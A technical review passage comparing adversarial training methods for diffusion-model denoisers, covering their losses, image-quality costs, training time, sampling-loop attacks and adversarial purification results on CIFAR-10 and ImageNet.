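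The random version skips the gradient step and uses the random start as $d$. It takes less computing, but it removed much less noise when Briglia and colleagues trained on corrupted images. They compare it to randomized smoothing because both methods add random noise. But it provides no certificate, since the training gives no proven limit on how far the output can move.

### Why the perturbation cannot be large at every step

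If equivariance held exactly for shifts of every size, every noisy input would imply the same clean picture. A large enough shift can turn any noisy image into any other, and under equivariance a shift never changes the implied clean picture. The right-hand term of the loss therefore pulls the model towards a single average image, while the ordinary loss pulls it towards the variety in the training data.

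This would explain why Briglia and colleagues saw over-smoothed images when they raised the overall weight from 0.3 to 0.5. It may also explain why training can tolerate the largest shifts at the noisiest steps. At step 1000 almost nothing is left of the picture, so even a perfect denoiser could do little better than guess the average. By step 250 the picture is recognisable, and a shift may be a real difference between two pictures that the denoiser should preserve.

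Briglia and colleagues support their loss with a derivation that treats the perturbation as an extra Gaussian noising step. The actual perturbation is a gradient step clipped to a limit, which isn't Gaussian. The derivation therefore gives a reason to try the loss but doesn't prove that a model trained this way learns the right distribution; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

### Training for the denoiser's own errors

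*Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) arrives at almost the same loss from a problem that involves no attacker. A denoiser trains on correctly noised photographs, but during generation it works on its own previous output, which carries the errors of every earlier step. Samplers that skip steps make the mismatch worse. *ADT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same mismatch by fine-tuning with "adversarial supervision".

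One remedy would be to run the sampler during training and train on its actual outputs, but this takes a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on one distribution of inputs, whereas this method minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of that one. If the sampler's real outputs lie within that distance, the training covers them without generating them.

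Let $q$ be the distribution of correctly noised photographs and $p_\theta$ the distribution that the sampler produces. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_t\;\sup_{\tilde q_t}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tilde q_t(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\bigr)$$

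where the inputs $x_{t+1}$ may follow any distribution $\tilde q_t$ within a divergence $\eta_0$ of $q$, but the outputs $x_t$ must follow $q$ itself. In other words, a sampling step should lead back to the correct distribution even if it starts from a slightly wrong one.

Wang and colleagues prove that this stops errors from accumulating. They assume that the worst-case loss is at most $\eta_0$ at every step and that the seed noise is within a divergence of $\eta_0$ from the correct distribution. The sampler's output at step $t+1$ is then one of the input distributions that the training covers, so the next output is also within $\eta_0$ of the correct distribution. Repeating this argument for each step gives the same bound for the finished picture. For ordinary training, their corresponding bound grows with each step. The guarantee depends on a small worst-case loss, which training might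 not achieve.

To make the objective computable, they show that it is equivalent to predicting noise in perturbed images. For some perturbation $\delta_t$, which depends on the photograph and the noise, the loss is

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+s_t\epsilon+\delta_t,\,t\bigr)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta_t}{s_t}\right\|^2$$

To recover $x_0$ from the perturbed input, the denoiser must predict $\epsilon+\delta_t/s_t$, which is what remains after subtracting $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ from that input and dividing by $s_t$. Training on this target, with $d=\delta_t/s_t$, gives the simpler equivariance loss that Briglia and colleagues considered and then modified.

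The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\delta_t$ exists but doesn't show how to find it. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with the worst perturbation below a chosen length, which turns the problem into adversarial training. They justify this with a proof that $\delta_t$ is probably small, but the proof has gaps. Its last line drops the divergence, which is valid only if the divergence is at most 1. It also applies an inequality about Euclidean length to the sum of the absolute changes, which can be √3072 ≈ 55 times larger for a CIFAR-10 image. So the theorem links distributionally robust optimization to perturbed noise prediction, but the further step to adversarial training is closer to a reasonable approximation.

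### A cheap way to find the perturbation

Standard adversarial training computes several gradients to find each perturbation, then another to update the weights. Wang and colleagues use free adversarial training, a shortcut borrowed from work on classifiers, which computes the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights in one backward pass.

For each batch, the program draws images, steps and noise and sets $\delta$ to zero. It then computes the loss, moves $\delta$ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and updates the weights with the gradient from the same pass, repeating this three or five times. The first update for each batch is ordinary training because $\delta$ is still zero, and later updates use progressively stronger perturbations. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training with the same number of weight updates.

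Wang and colleagues keep the perturbations small. They tried distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, so the longest perturbation that any weight update could use had a length between 0.1 and 2.0. By contrast, the random version of Briglia and colleagues' method typically shifts a CIFAR-10 image by a length of 16 at step 250 and 33 at step 1000. The two methods have similar loss functions but train the denoiser on very different inputs. This may be why Wang and colleagues' method tends to improve ordinary images while Briglia and colleagues' method tends to smooth them.

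Wang and colleagues' experiments also show that invariance does not always fail. One of their comparison methods, ADM-IP, adds a little Gaussian noise to the input but keeps the original $\epsilon$ as the target, so the denoiser learns to leave part of the added noise out of its prediction. With the standard sampler, ADM-IP gave better images than ordinary fine-tuning at 20 and 50 steps on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though worse ones at 5 steps on CIFAR-10. A slightly wrong target evidently does little harm when the added noise is small and random. The FID of 356.9 probably resulted from much larger shifts and a direct penalty on responding to them.

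They also apply adversarial training to consistency models, which turn a noisy image into a finished picture in one pass. These networks learn by matching their outputs for neighbouring steps of the noising process. Because they return a picture instead of noise, the correct output is the same with or without the perturbation, so invariance is the right property here.

### What the two methods leave untested

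Briglia and colleagues want a model that tolerates corrupted training images and disturbances during generation. They attack the image inside the sampling loop and present this as a way to study the model's sensitivity rather than a realistic attack. Their main experiments use models without text prompts, so they provide little evidence about altered prompts or uploaded pictures sent to a text-to-image service.

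Wang and colleagues aim to generate better images in fewer steps, and their models include a text-to-image consistency model built on Stable Diffusion. Despite their paper's title, they measure only image quality and how well the images match the prompts, and they do not attack any of their models. Neither group tests a model that contains a backdoor.

### Perturbations found through a classifier

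A third kind of adversarial training prepares a denoiser for purification. To purify a photograph that an attacker may have perturbed, a user adds noise, often about 100 steps' worth, and then denoises the photograph so that a classifier will label it correctly. A perturbation that causes a large error in the noise estimate may not change the label, so the training uses a classifier to look for perturbations that change it.

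*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), which alternates between two steps. The first step searches for a perturbation while keeping the denoiser and a trained classifier fixed. It computes the clean image implied by the denoiser's estimate, gives that image to the classifier, and adjusts the perturbation over five rounds to increase the classifier's error. The second step keeps the perturbation fixed and trains the denoiser to recover the original image.

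Liu and colleagues reshape the perturbation between the two tasks so that it looks like Gaussian noise. They draw as many Gaussian numbers as the perturbation has values, sort both lists, and replace the smallest value with the smallest Gaussian number, and so on up the lists. For example, a perturbation of (0.9, −0.1, 0.2) and draws of −1.3, 0.4 and 0.6 give (0.6, −1.3, 0.4). The values keep their order, but their sizes are now typical of noise. Fine-tuning without this mapping did much more damage to the model's ability to generate images.

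The mapped perturbation $\epsilon_\delta$ then replaces a small part of the ordinary noise:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+s_t\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\,\epsilon+\lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\right)$$

In this formula, $\lambda_t$ is the perturbation's share, equal to $0.03\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}/s_t$ but capped at 0.3. Below the cap, the perturbation enters the noisy image with weight $0.03\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, as if the photograph had carried a perturbation of size 0.03 before the noising began and both had faded together.

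Fine-tuning on perturbations found by searching through the classifier raised accuracy by four to five percentage points under attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When Liu and colleagues chose perturbations by squared error instead, accuracy under these attacks was no better than without fine-tuning. The advantage of searching through the classifier was less consistent under attacks that limit the overall size of the change.

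ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model of Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, changes the path from the noisy image to the clean one. Ordinary purification relies on noise to make the perturbed and clean photographs nearly indistinguishable, but enough noise to do this can also destroy the picture. ADBM trains the denoiser on a path that begins with the perturbation present and ends without it. If the perturbation is $\epsilon_a$ and purification starts at step $T$, the training input is

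$$x_t^d=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+s_t\epsilon+c_t\epsilon_a,\qquad c_t=\frac{s_t^2}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\cdot\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{s_T^2}$$

and the target is $\epsilon+(c_t/s_t)\,\epsilon_a$. With $T=100$ and the usual schedule, $c_t$ is 0.95 at step 100, 0.26 at step 50 and zero at the clean image. Li and colleagues derived this coefficient so that the perturbation drops out of the formula for a sampling step. That matters because a user who receives a suspect photograph cannot separate the perturbation from it. The user can therefore run an ordinary sampler with the new weights.

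ADBM finds the adversarial perturbation $\epsilon_a$ by maximising a frozen classifier's error on the clean image implied by the denoiser's output, using three gradient steps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. It keeps the random noise and the diffusion timestep fixed throughout each search, because redrawing them would change the gradient's direction at every step. Leaving out the classifier, or letting either the noise or the timestep vary, removed most of ADBM's advantage over ordinary purification.

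Li and colleagues prove that if the training loss is at most $\delta$, single-step purification returns an image whose expected squared distance from the original is at most $\delta$ times a constant, which is about 11.5 for $T=100$. This bound is an average over the random noise and requires the loss to be small for the attacker's own perturbation, so it is not a certificate for new attacks.

In all four methods, the correct noise estimate includes the perturbation. They differ mainly in how they choose it and where in the noising process it is strongest:

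| Method | Purpose | Search for the perturbation | Where the shift in the noisy image is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briglia and colleagues | Tolerate corrupted data and disturbed sampling | One step to change the noise estimate as much as possible, or none | Noisiest steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Reduce errors that build up in sampling | A few steps to raise the denoiser's own loss | Same length limit at every step |
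| ADDT | Purify photographs for a classifier | Five steps to raise a classifier's error | Steps with little noise |
| ADBM | Purify photographs for a classifier | Three steps to raise a classifier's error | Start of purification, at step 100 to 200 |

A trigger in the seed noise enters at step 1000. ADBM's fine-tuning uses only steps up to 200, and ADDT's perturbation makes up only about 0.0002 of the noise at step 1000. So neither method meaningfully trains the denoiser to resist changes to the seed noise, even if the denoiser purifies photographs well.

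## What does adversarial training cost in image quality and computing time?

Adversarial training on clean photographs made generated images much worse in Briglia and colleagues' experiments but usually better in Wang and colleagues'. Briglia and colleagues' method takes about two and a half times as long as ordinary training, while Wang and colleagues' takes about the same time.

### Clean and corrupted training photographs

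Briglia and colleagues trained models from scratch with the ordinary loss and with their equivariance loss, then repeated the comparison after adding Gaussian noise to 90% of the training photographs. The stronger noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 40% of the natural spread of pixel values in CIFAR-10. Training used no information about which photographs were noisy, and FID always measured the distance from clean ones. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's FID, then the adversarially trained model's.

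| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | LSUN (bedrooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 7.2 → 28.68 | 3.49 → 19.83 | 9.90 → 57.13 |
| 90% noisy, standard deviation 0.1 | 58.05 → 24.70 | 54.90 → 14.54 | 53.81 → 44.07 |
| 90% noisy, standard deviation 0.2 | 102.68 → 24.81 | 96.03 → 16.53 | 95.85 → 44.27 |

On clean photographs, adversarial training raised FID fourfold for CIFAR-10 and nearly sixfold for faces and bedrooms. Briglia and colleagues call this "a slight increase", which is inconsistent with their own figures. The gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models was smaller with the faster DDIM sampler, mostly because the ordinary models did worse with it, but FID on CIFAR-10 still rose from 11.62 to 31.20.

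They suggest that their model's FID is worse because the model removes background clutter that real CIFAR-10 photographs contain. The objects in their sample images remain recognisable, but the Inception Score, which does not compare images with real photographs, also fell, from 8.95 to 7.04. This score is higher when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. They acknowledge that, on clean bedroom photographs, the smoothing removes fine detail and reduces variety.

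Reduced variety raises FID directly. If the generated images' features had the right mean but only $k$ times the right standard deviation in every direction, the formula for FID would reduce to

$$\mathrm{FID}=(1-k)^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

How much of the increase came from lost variety rather than lost detail is unknown.

When trained on noisy photographs, the ordinary model learns the noise as part of the picture and reproduces it. The adversarially trained model discards most of it, and doubling the noise barely changes its score. Its FID of 24.81 is far worse than the 7.2 that ordinary training achieves on clean photographs, so a developer who can remove the noisy photographs should do that instead. The experiments cover only 0% and 90% corruption, so they don't show how many photographs must be noisy before adversarial training helps. The method could easily do harm when only a few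 are.

Oddly, the adversarially trained models scored better on all three datasets after training on noisy photographs than on clean ones. One guess is that the smoothing removes some fine variation and the added noise partly makes up for it.

Adversarial training lowered FID on ImageNet from 97.6 to 83.8 at the weaker noise level and from 129.4 to 80.3 at the stronger one, with the photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and 90% of them noisy. Briglia and colleagues describe these results as early and give no figure for clean ImageNet.

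Searching for harmful perturbations, rather than choosing them at random, made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the scores at the two noise levels were 79.21 and 68.04 with random perturbations, and 24.70 and 24.81 with adversarial ones. At the weaker noise level, training with random perturbations did worse than ordinary training.

Other methods for noisy data need information about which photographs are noisy and by how much. When Briglia and colleagues gave one of these methods unreliable information, its FID was between 94.5 and 109.7 on the noisy collections. One version was a severe test, with the labels marking photographs as clean or noisy right only 10% of the time. On clean data, the same method had FIDs of 14.0 and 14.9, about half the FID of adversarial training.

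Changing the weight of each example in the loss may offer some protection with less added computing time and less loss of image quality. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (2026) compares three such losses on CIFAR-10. They gave similar FIDs on clean data, and with 30% contamination the best scored 77.5, 15.5 points better than the standard loss. The models were deliberately small and the training short, so these scores cannot be compared with Briglia and colleagues'.

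### Choosing how much to smooth

The weight on the equivariance term controls the trade-off between detail and tolerance of noise. Briglia and colleagues trained bedroom models with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, noise from the training photographs was still visible in the generated images. At 0.2, much less noise remained, but the rooms had lost detail. They used 0.3 for their main results.

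Sample images show this trade-off, but FID is not reported for each weight, so it is unclear how much quality a smaller weight would recover. Longer training also restored some detail, which suggests that the models learn a smoothed version of the pictures before the finer features.

In the controlled experiment with butterfly pictures, the adversarially trained and ordinary models performed about equally well on clean data. This doesn't conflict with the large losses on real photographs, because the simplified butterfly pictures contain little fine detail to lose.

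### Memorised photographs and fewer sampling steps

A diffusion model sometimes reproduces a training photograph almost exactly, which can expose private or copyrighted images. Briglia and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on clean CIFAR-10, one of them adversarially, and used an image-recognition network to measure how closely the images resembled the training photographs. The adversarially trained model produced fewer images with a similarity above 0.9, which roughly means the same photograph.

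The result appears as a histogram without a count. The smoothing could also explain part of the difference, since a blurred copy of a photograph would probably score lower than a sharp one. Blurring the ordinary model's images by a similar amount and measuring them again would help separate reduced memorisation from reduced sharpness.

The adversarially trained model also coped better when the sampler took fewer steps. The FIDs on clean CIFAR-10 were:

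| Sampling steps | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 224.38 | 37.89 |
| 500 | 28.07 | 24.34 |
| 1000 | 7.2 | 28.68 |

At 500 steps, the ordinary model still had the higher Inception Score, 8.46 to 7.53. Its result at 300 steps is surprisingly poor. An ordinary model in Wang and colleagues' experiments had an FID of 4.55 with only 50 steps of the standard sampler, so the poor result is probably due to how Briglia and colleagues shortened the sampling. The table shows that adversarial training made their model less sensitive to skipped steps, but this is a weak reason to use the method for speed.

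### When adversarial training improves clean images

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an already trained model, ADM, on clean photographs. One copy received their adversarial training. A control received the same number of ordinary weight updates, to separate the effect of the perturbations from that of extra training. They then generated images with the standard sampler, DDIM, DPM-Solver (designed for few steps) and ES (which slightly reduces the predicted noise). In this table, the control's FID comes first and the adversarially trained model's second.

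| Data and sampler | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 36.91 → 37.15 | 21.94 → 15.88 | 4.34 → 3.34 | 3.02 → 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 29.30 → 26.38 | 12.06 → 9.30 | 4.15 → 3.07 | 4.22 → 3.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ES | 63.46 → 41.07 | 17.03 → 14.68 | 2.52 → 2.48 | 2.45 → 2.35 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver | 22.98 → 18.40 | 5.29 → 4.81 | 3.12 → 3.01 | 2.97 → 3.00 |
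| ImageNet, standard | 78.87 → 45.65 | 27.82 → 19.18 | 5.26 → 4.01 | 3.48 → 3.16 |
| ImageNet, DDIM | 60.32 → 43.04 | 15.04 → 12.15 | 5.48 → 4.67 | 4.38 → 4.34 |
| ImageNet, ES | 72.30 → 43.95 | 21.58 → 14.12 | 3.64 → 3.45 | 2.98 → 3.10 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver | 27.82 → 17.36 | 7.22 → 5.78 | 4.15 → 4.34 | 4.13 → 4.10 |

Adversarial training beat the control in 38 of 40 comparisons across all the settings tested from 5 to 50 steps. The gains were largest with few steps, where each step is larger and introduces more error. By 200 steps, several differences were too small to be meaningful.

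Adversarial training did not reduce variety much either. On ImageNet with 50 steps of the standard sampler, recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety a model covers, rose from 0.57 to 0.59. Precision, which measures the share of generated images that look realistic, rose from 0.73 to 0.77. Some other results were slightly worse. For example, the Inception Score on ImageNet fell from 41.31 to 39.10 with 50 steps of DPM-Solver.

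Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated CIFAR-10 images and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was 91.6% for the classifier trained on images from the adversarially trained model, 91.0% for the one trained on images from ordinary ADM, and 92.5% for one trained on real photographs.

Part of the FID advantage may come from tuning. The main results use the perturbation setting with the best overall FID on each dataset, while the comparison methods kept the settings from their original papers.

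### Why do the results disagree?

The most likely reason is the size of the perturbations, since those used by Briglia and colleagues are much larger at most steps. In the earlier version of their work, they warned that large perturbations in the phase when the picture takes shape can merge separate groups of images and smooth away the differences between them.

Wang and colleagues tested perturbation size over a much narrower range. On CIFAR-10 with ten steps of the standard sampler, moving the perturbation by 0.1 at a time gave an FID of 15.88. Moving it by 0.5 gave 27.57, worse than the control's 21.94, so a perturbation can be too large to help. But moving it by only 0.05 gave 25.48, also worse than the control, even though a smaller change should make the training more like ordinary fine-tuning. Their method reuses each batch several times, which might explain this. These results support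 size as an explanation but don't settle it, and extending them to Briglia and colleagues' much larger perturbations is a guess.

The number of sampling steps explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' gains shrink as the number of steps rises, and Briglia and colleagues' adversarially trained model also had the better FID at 300 and 500 steps. Both results suggest that adversarial training helps a model tolerate sampling in fewer steps. With 1000 steps there may be little left to gain, which would explain why FID did not improve, but hardly why it was four times as high.

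The choice of sampler does not explain the conflict, because both groups tried the standard sampler and DDIM, and each group's main result held with both. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' gains either, since their control model scored 4.34 on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps, better than Briglia and colleagues' ordinary model did with 1000.

Wang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch, which removes any protection that starting from a finished model might give image quality. The adversarially trained model produced worse images than the ordinary one for the first 100,000 updates, but better images by 200,000. Adversarial training from scratch therefore does not ruin the images when the perturbations are small. It is unknown whether fine-tuning would reduce the damage from large perturbations, because Briglia and colleagues' fine-tuning results cover only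 noisy data.

Briglia and colleagues also limit how much each pixel can change, rather than the overall length of the change. That alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because when Wang and colleagues tried a per-pixel limit, FID was still better than the control's in three of four settings.

The effect of the difference between the two losses remains untested. Neither group trained the same model with each loss at several matched perturbation sizes, which would show whether the difference matters.

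### Training time

An ordinary training step runs the denoiser forwards once and backwards once. Briglia and colleagues do both passes on the original image and on the shifted one, plus another backward pass to find the shift. They put the total at about 2.5 times the computing time of ordinary training. The random version takes less time because it doesn't search for a shift.

Fine-tuning can reduce the extra computing time. When Briglia and colleagues used the equivariance loss only for the last 100 epochs on noisy CelebA faces, FID was 23.3 at the weaker noise level and 25.8 at the stronger one. They call these results similar to training with the loss from scratch, but models trained that way had better scores of 14.54 and 16.53. Fine-tuning still achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training, which scored 65.4 and 100.68.

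Wang and colleagues use free adversarial training, which avoids the extra computation of a separate search. Conventional adversarial training with three search steps took 2.6 times as long for the same number of weight updates, and its images were no better overall. But free adversarial training uses each batch three or five times, so the model trains on only a third or a fifth as many different batches in the same number of updates.

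Fine-tuning a finished model also adds computing time. The main results took 150,000 fine-tuning updates on CIFAR-10, after 250,000 for the original model, and 50,000 on ImageNet, after 400,000. Fewer updates may not be enough to improve image quality with every sampler. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 100,000 updates, FID improved with 50 steps of the standard sampler and DDIM, but it was worse than the original model's with 20 steps of ES (5.98 against 5.11) and ten of DPM-Solver (6.05 against 5.46).

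Neither method slows down image generation, since the finished denoiser has the same structure and runs in the same way.

### What size of model have researchers tried?

Briglia and colleagues' largest images were 256-by-256-pixel pictures of bedrooms, and they leave larger, newer models to future work. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a text-to-image consistency model that produces 512-by-512-pixel images in a few steps. The training improved its FID from 25.43 to 23.34 with one step and from 12.62 to 10.68 with eight, and slightly raised a score for how well the images matched their prompts. These results are encouraging for small perturbations, but they do not show how large ones would affect a text-to-image model.

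There appears to be no published result from 2026 on adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed inputs, for a current large text-to-image denoiser. *Generative Adversarial Diffusion* (Jun, Ko and Kang, 2025) uses "adversarial" in its other sense, training one network both to generate images and to tell them from real ones.

Another approach makes the image autoencoder more tolerant of errors and leaves the denoiser's training unchanged. In *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained mainly for accurate reconstruction can squeeze its latents into a very narrow region. A small sampling error then produces a latent that the decoder cannot turn into a sensible picture. Their loss makes the encoder add more randomness to each latent, so the decoder learns to handle a wider region,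 and it improved generation across several latent diffusion models. Like Wang and colleagues' method, it targets errors that arise in normal sampling.

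## How much deliberate perturbation does an adversarially trained denoiser withstand?

When an attacker disturbs the image at every step of generation, Briglia and colleagues' adversarially trained denoiser makes much better images than an ordinary one, but its images are still poor. In purification, adversarial training gives a modest gain, raising classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five to seven percentage points under strong attacks that change each pixel slightly. Early tests made purification look far safer than it is.

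### An attack inside the sampling loop

The attack that Briglia and colleagues designed requires the denoiser's weights and the ability to alter the partly noisy image between steps. At each attacked step, the program does the following:

1. It computes $\mu(x_t)$, the next image that the sampler would produce before adding fresh noise.
2. It adds a little Gaussian noise to $x_t$ to make a copy $x'_t$, and computes $\mu(x'_t)$.
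3. It finds the direction in which changing $x_t$ would push these two results furthest apart.
4. It moves every pixel by $\sigma_t$ in that direction and returns the image to the sampler.

In symbols,

$$x_t^{\mathrm{adv}}=x_t+\sigma_t\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x_t}\left\|\mu(x_t)-\mu(x'_t)\right\|^2\right)$$

The step size $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise that the sampler already adds. Briglia and colleagues chose it so that the denoiser would still receive roughly the usual amount of noise for that step. On the usual schedule, $\sigma_t$ is about 0.07 at step 250 and 0.10 at step 500. Their training allows shifts of roughly 0.5 and 1 per pixel at those steps, so each disturbance is well within the range used in training. The disturbances are difficult to withstand because they are repeated hundreds of times.

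They also tried two stronger versions. One takes 20 smaller gradient steps at each sampling step. The other also averages each gradient over five random draws, because the sampler's randomness makes a single gradient unreliable. Each cell below gives the CIFAR-10 FID of the ordinary model, then that of the adversarially trained one.

| Attack | 250 steps attacked | 500 | 750 | All 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
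| One gradient step | 49.8 → 19.29 | 131.7 → 52.0 | 190.4 → 90.7 | 243.4 → 127.7 |
| 20 gradient steps | 55.7 → 22.7 | 134.5 → 55.8 | 200.3 → 98.1 | 248.1 → 128.6 |
| 20 averaged gradient steps | 57.6 → 25.9 | 132.7 → 61.2 | 195.99 → 100.2 | 248.6 → 132.6 |

The adversarially trained model's FID is between 39% and 53% of the ordinary model's throughout. Briglia and colleagues say it still generates images of "decent fidelity" with half the steps attacked. That is generous, since its FID is then 52.0, close to the 58.05 that an ordinary model scored after training on mostly noisy photographs. They agree that generation fails for both models with 750 steps attacked.

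The stronger versions of the attack do little extra damage. One gradient step may already find a harmful direction, or the direction may matter less than the size of the change. Each attacked step adds a change about as large as the sampler's fresh noise, and random changes of that size might also spoil the images. Briglia and colleagues report no test of such random changes, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the choice of direction.

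Equivariance should help because the sampler then treats a shift as leftover noise and gradually removes it. If an attacker shifts the image once, at step $t$, and the denoiser is exactly equivariant, the fraction of the shift that remains at a later stage of generation, step $s$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_s}}\cdot\frac{1-\bar\alpha_s}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

If the denoiser is perfectly equivariant, 20% of a shift added at step 500 remains at step 250, and none remains in the finished picture. An invariant denoiser would not remove the shift, and the sampler would magnify it about 3.6 times by the end. Real denoisers are only approximately equivariant, and an attacker who disturbs all 1000 steps keeps adding shifts, including in the last steps, when the sampler has little time to remove them.

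### Why does a light attack improve the score?

Without any attack, the adversarially trained model has an FID of 28.68. Attacking 250 steps lowers its FID to 19.29, 22.7 or 25.9, depending on the attack, so its images appear to improve. The ordinary model gets much worse under attack, with its FID rising from 7.2 to at least 49.8.

Briglia and colleagues do not explain this, but the model's FID also improved when they cut sampling from 1000 steps to 500 or trained it on noisy photographs. According to their appendix, objects became more detailed and colours brighter with 500 steps. Like the light attack, both changes disturb a model that smooths its images too much. The likeliest explanation is that the attack restores some of the variation that the smoothing removed. The ordinary model has little missing variation to restore, so the same attack only harms it.

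Applying random changes of the same size at the same steps would test this explanation. If they also lowered the FID, the improvement would not come from resisting an attacker. Briglia and colleagues also do not specify which 250 steps they attacked, which matters because early changes can alter a picture's layout, while late ones mostly affect its texture.

The result also shows a problem with measuring attacks by FID. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot show whether an attack changed any particular image. A more direct test would generate each image twice from the same random draws, with and without the attack, and measure the difference.

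Few people could use this attack in practice, and anyone who can run code inside the sampling loop can simply replace the finished picture. Briglia and colleagues state that they don't intend it as a practical attack. The experiment doesn't cover a more plausible attacker, who sets the seed noise once and has no further influence. The attack also pushes the image away from its normal course without aiming for a particular picture, so it measures general sensitivity. A model that does well on it could still be easy to steer towards a chosen target.

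### What do adversarially trained purifiers gain?

Purification is a more realistic test because the attacker only has to submit a picture. The usual baseline, DiffPure, purifies the picture with an ordinary denoiser. The measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker perturbs them.

Liu and colleagues compared DiffPure with and without ADDT, their fine-tuning method based on a classifier's errors. Li and colleagues did the same for ADBM, which trains the denoiser on a path from the perturbed picture to the clean one. In both studies, the attacker knew the weights of the purifier and the classifier.

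| Method and data | Limit on the attack | Gradient steps | Ordinary denoiser | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDT, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 20 | 55.96% | 62.11% |
| ADDT, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 200 | 48.93% | 55.76% |
| ADDT, ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 20 | 46.92% | 48.02% |
| ADDT, ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 200 | 35.31% | 35.83% |
| ADBM, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 200 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
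| ADBM, CIFAR-10 | Absolute changes sum to 12 | 200 | 44.3% | 49.6% |
| ADBM, CIFAR-10 | Length of 1 | 200 | 60.8% | 63.3% |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is consistent, but about half the pictures remain vulnerable to small changes in each pixel. On ImageNet, the gain is only 0.52 percentage points, or about five of the 1024 pictures tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets may need larger denoisers and more training data. Testing is also slow at this scale, as the stronger attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

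Adversarial training has little effect on accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, which went from 89.26% to 89.94% with ADDT and from 92.5% to 91.9% with ADBM. ADDT made the denoiser worse at generating images, raising its FID from 3.196 to 5.190, while the same kind of fine-tuning on clean data raised it only to 3.500. This matters little if the denoiser is used only for purification. ADBM's fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many updates as the original training.

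These methods change only the denoiser, not the classifier. Both groups found that a denoiser fine-tuned with one classifier also protects others, so an owner could put the same denoiser in front of several classifiers, including ones that would be expensive to retrain.

Adversarially training the classifier itself gives stronger but narrower protection. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best such classifier kept 70.72% accuracy under per-pixel attacks, the kind it had trained on, compared with 47.7% for ADBM. When the attacker could concentrate the change in fewer pixels, with the absolute changes summing to 12, the classifier fell to 8.48% and ADBM kept 49.6%. A purifier is the better choice for someone who can't predict the form of the attack.

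### Why did purification once look safer?

Li and colleagues collected several estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, all with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel. The estimates range from 45.64% to 81.40%. The defence was essentially the same each time, but the attacks differed in quality.

Part of the problem was memory. DiffPure calls the denoiser about 100 times for each picture, and computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate values from every call, which needs more memory than a graphics card has. Early tests therefore approximated the gradient. One common shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), computes the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler function, typically one that returns its input unchanged. DiffPure appeared to keep 81.40% accuracy under this attack, compared with 71.29% under the gradient method in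 its original evaluation.

Li and colleagues computed the full gradient using gradient checkpointing, which takes longer because it saves only some intermediate values and recomputes the rest. An attack with 200 gradient steps, each averaged over 20 random purifications, reduced accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling either number made no real difference, which suggests that this type of attack had reached its limit.

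A better type of attack might still succeed. Purification draws new random noise every time, so an attacker prepares a perturbation against one set of draws and the defender uses another. An attacker can average over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT), to find a perturbation that works reasonably well on average, but the best perturbation for any particular set of draws may be quite different.

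Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the effect of randomness by fixing the random draws so that attacker and defender shared them. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, compared with 59.3% under random draws and EOT. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel and the BPDA shortcut, robust accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

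Perturbations computed for two different sets of random draws had a correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for the defender's draws to 0.17, which is still low. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker not knowing the random draws.

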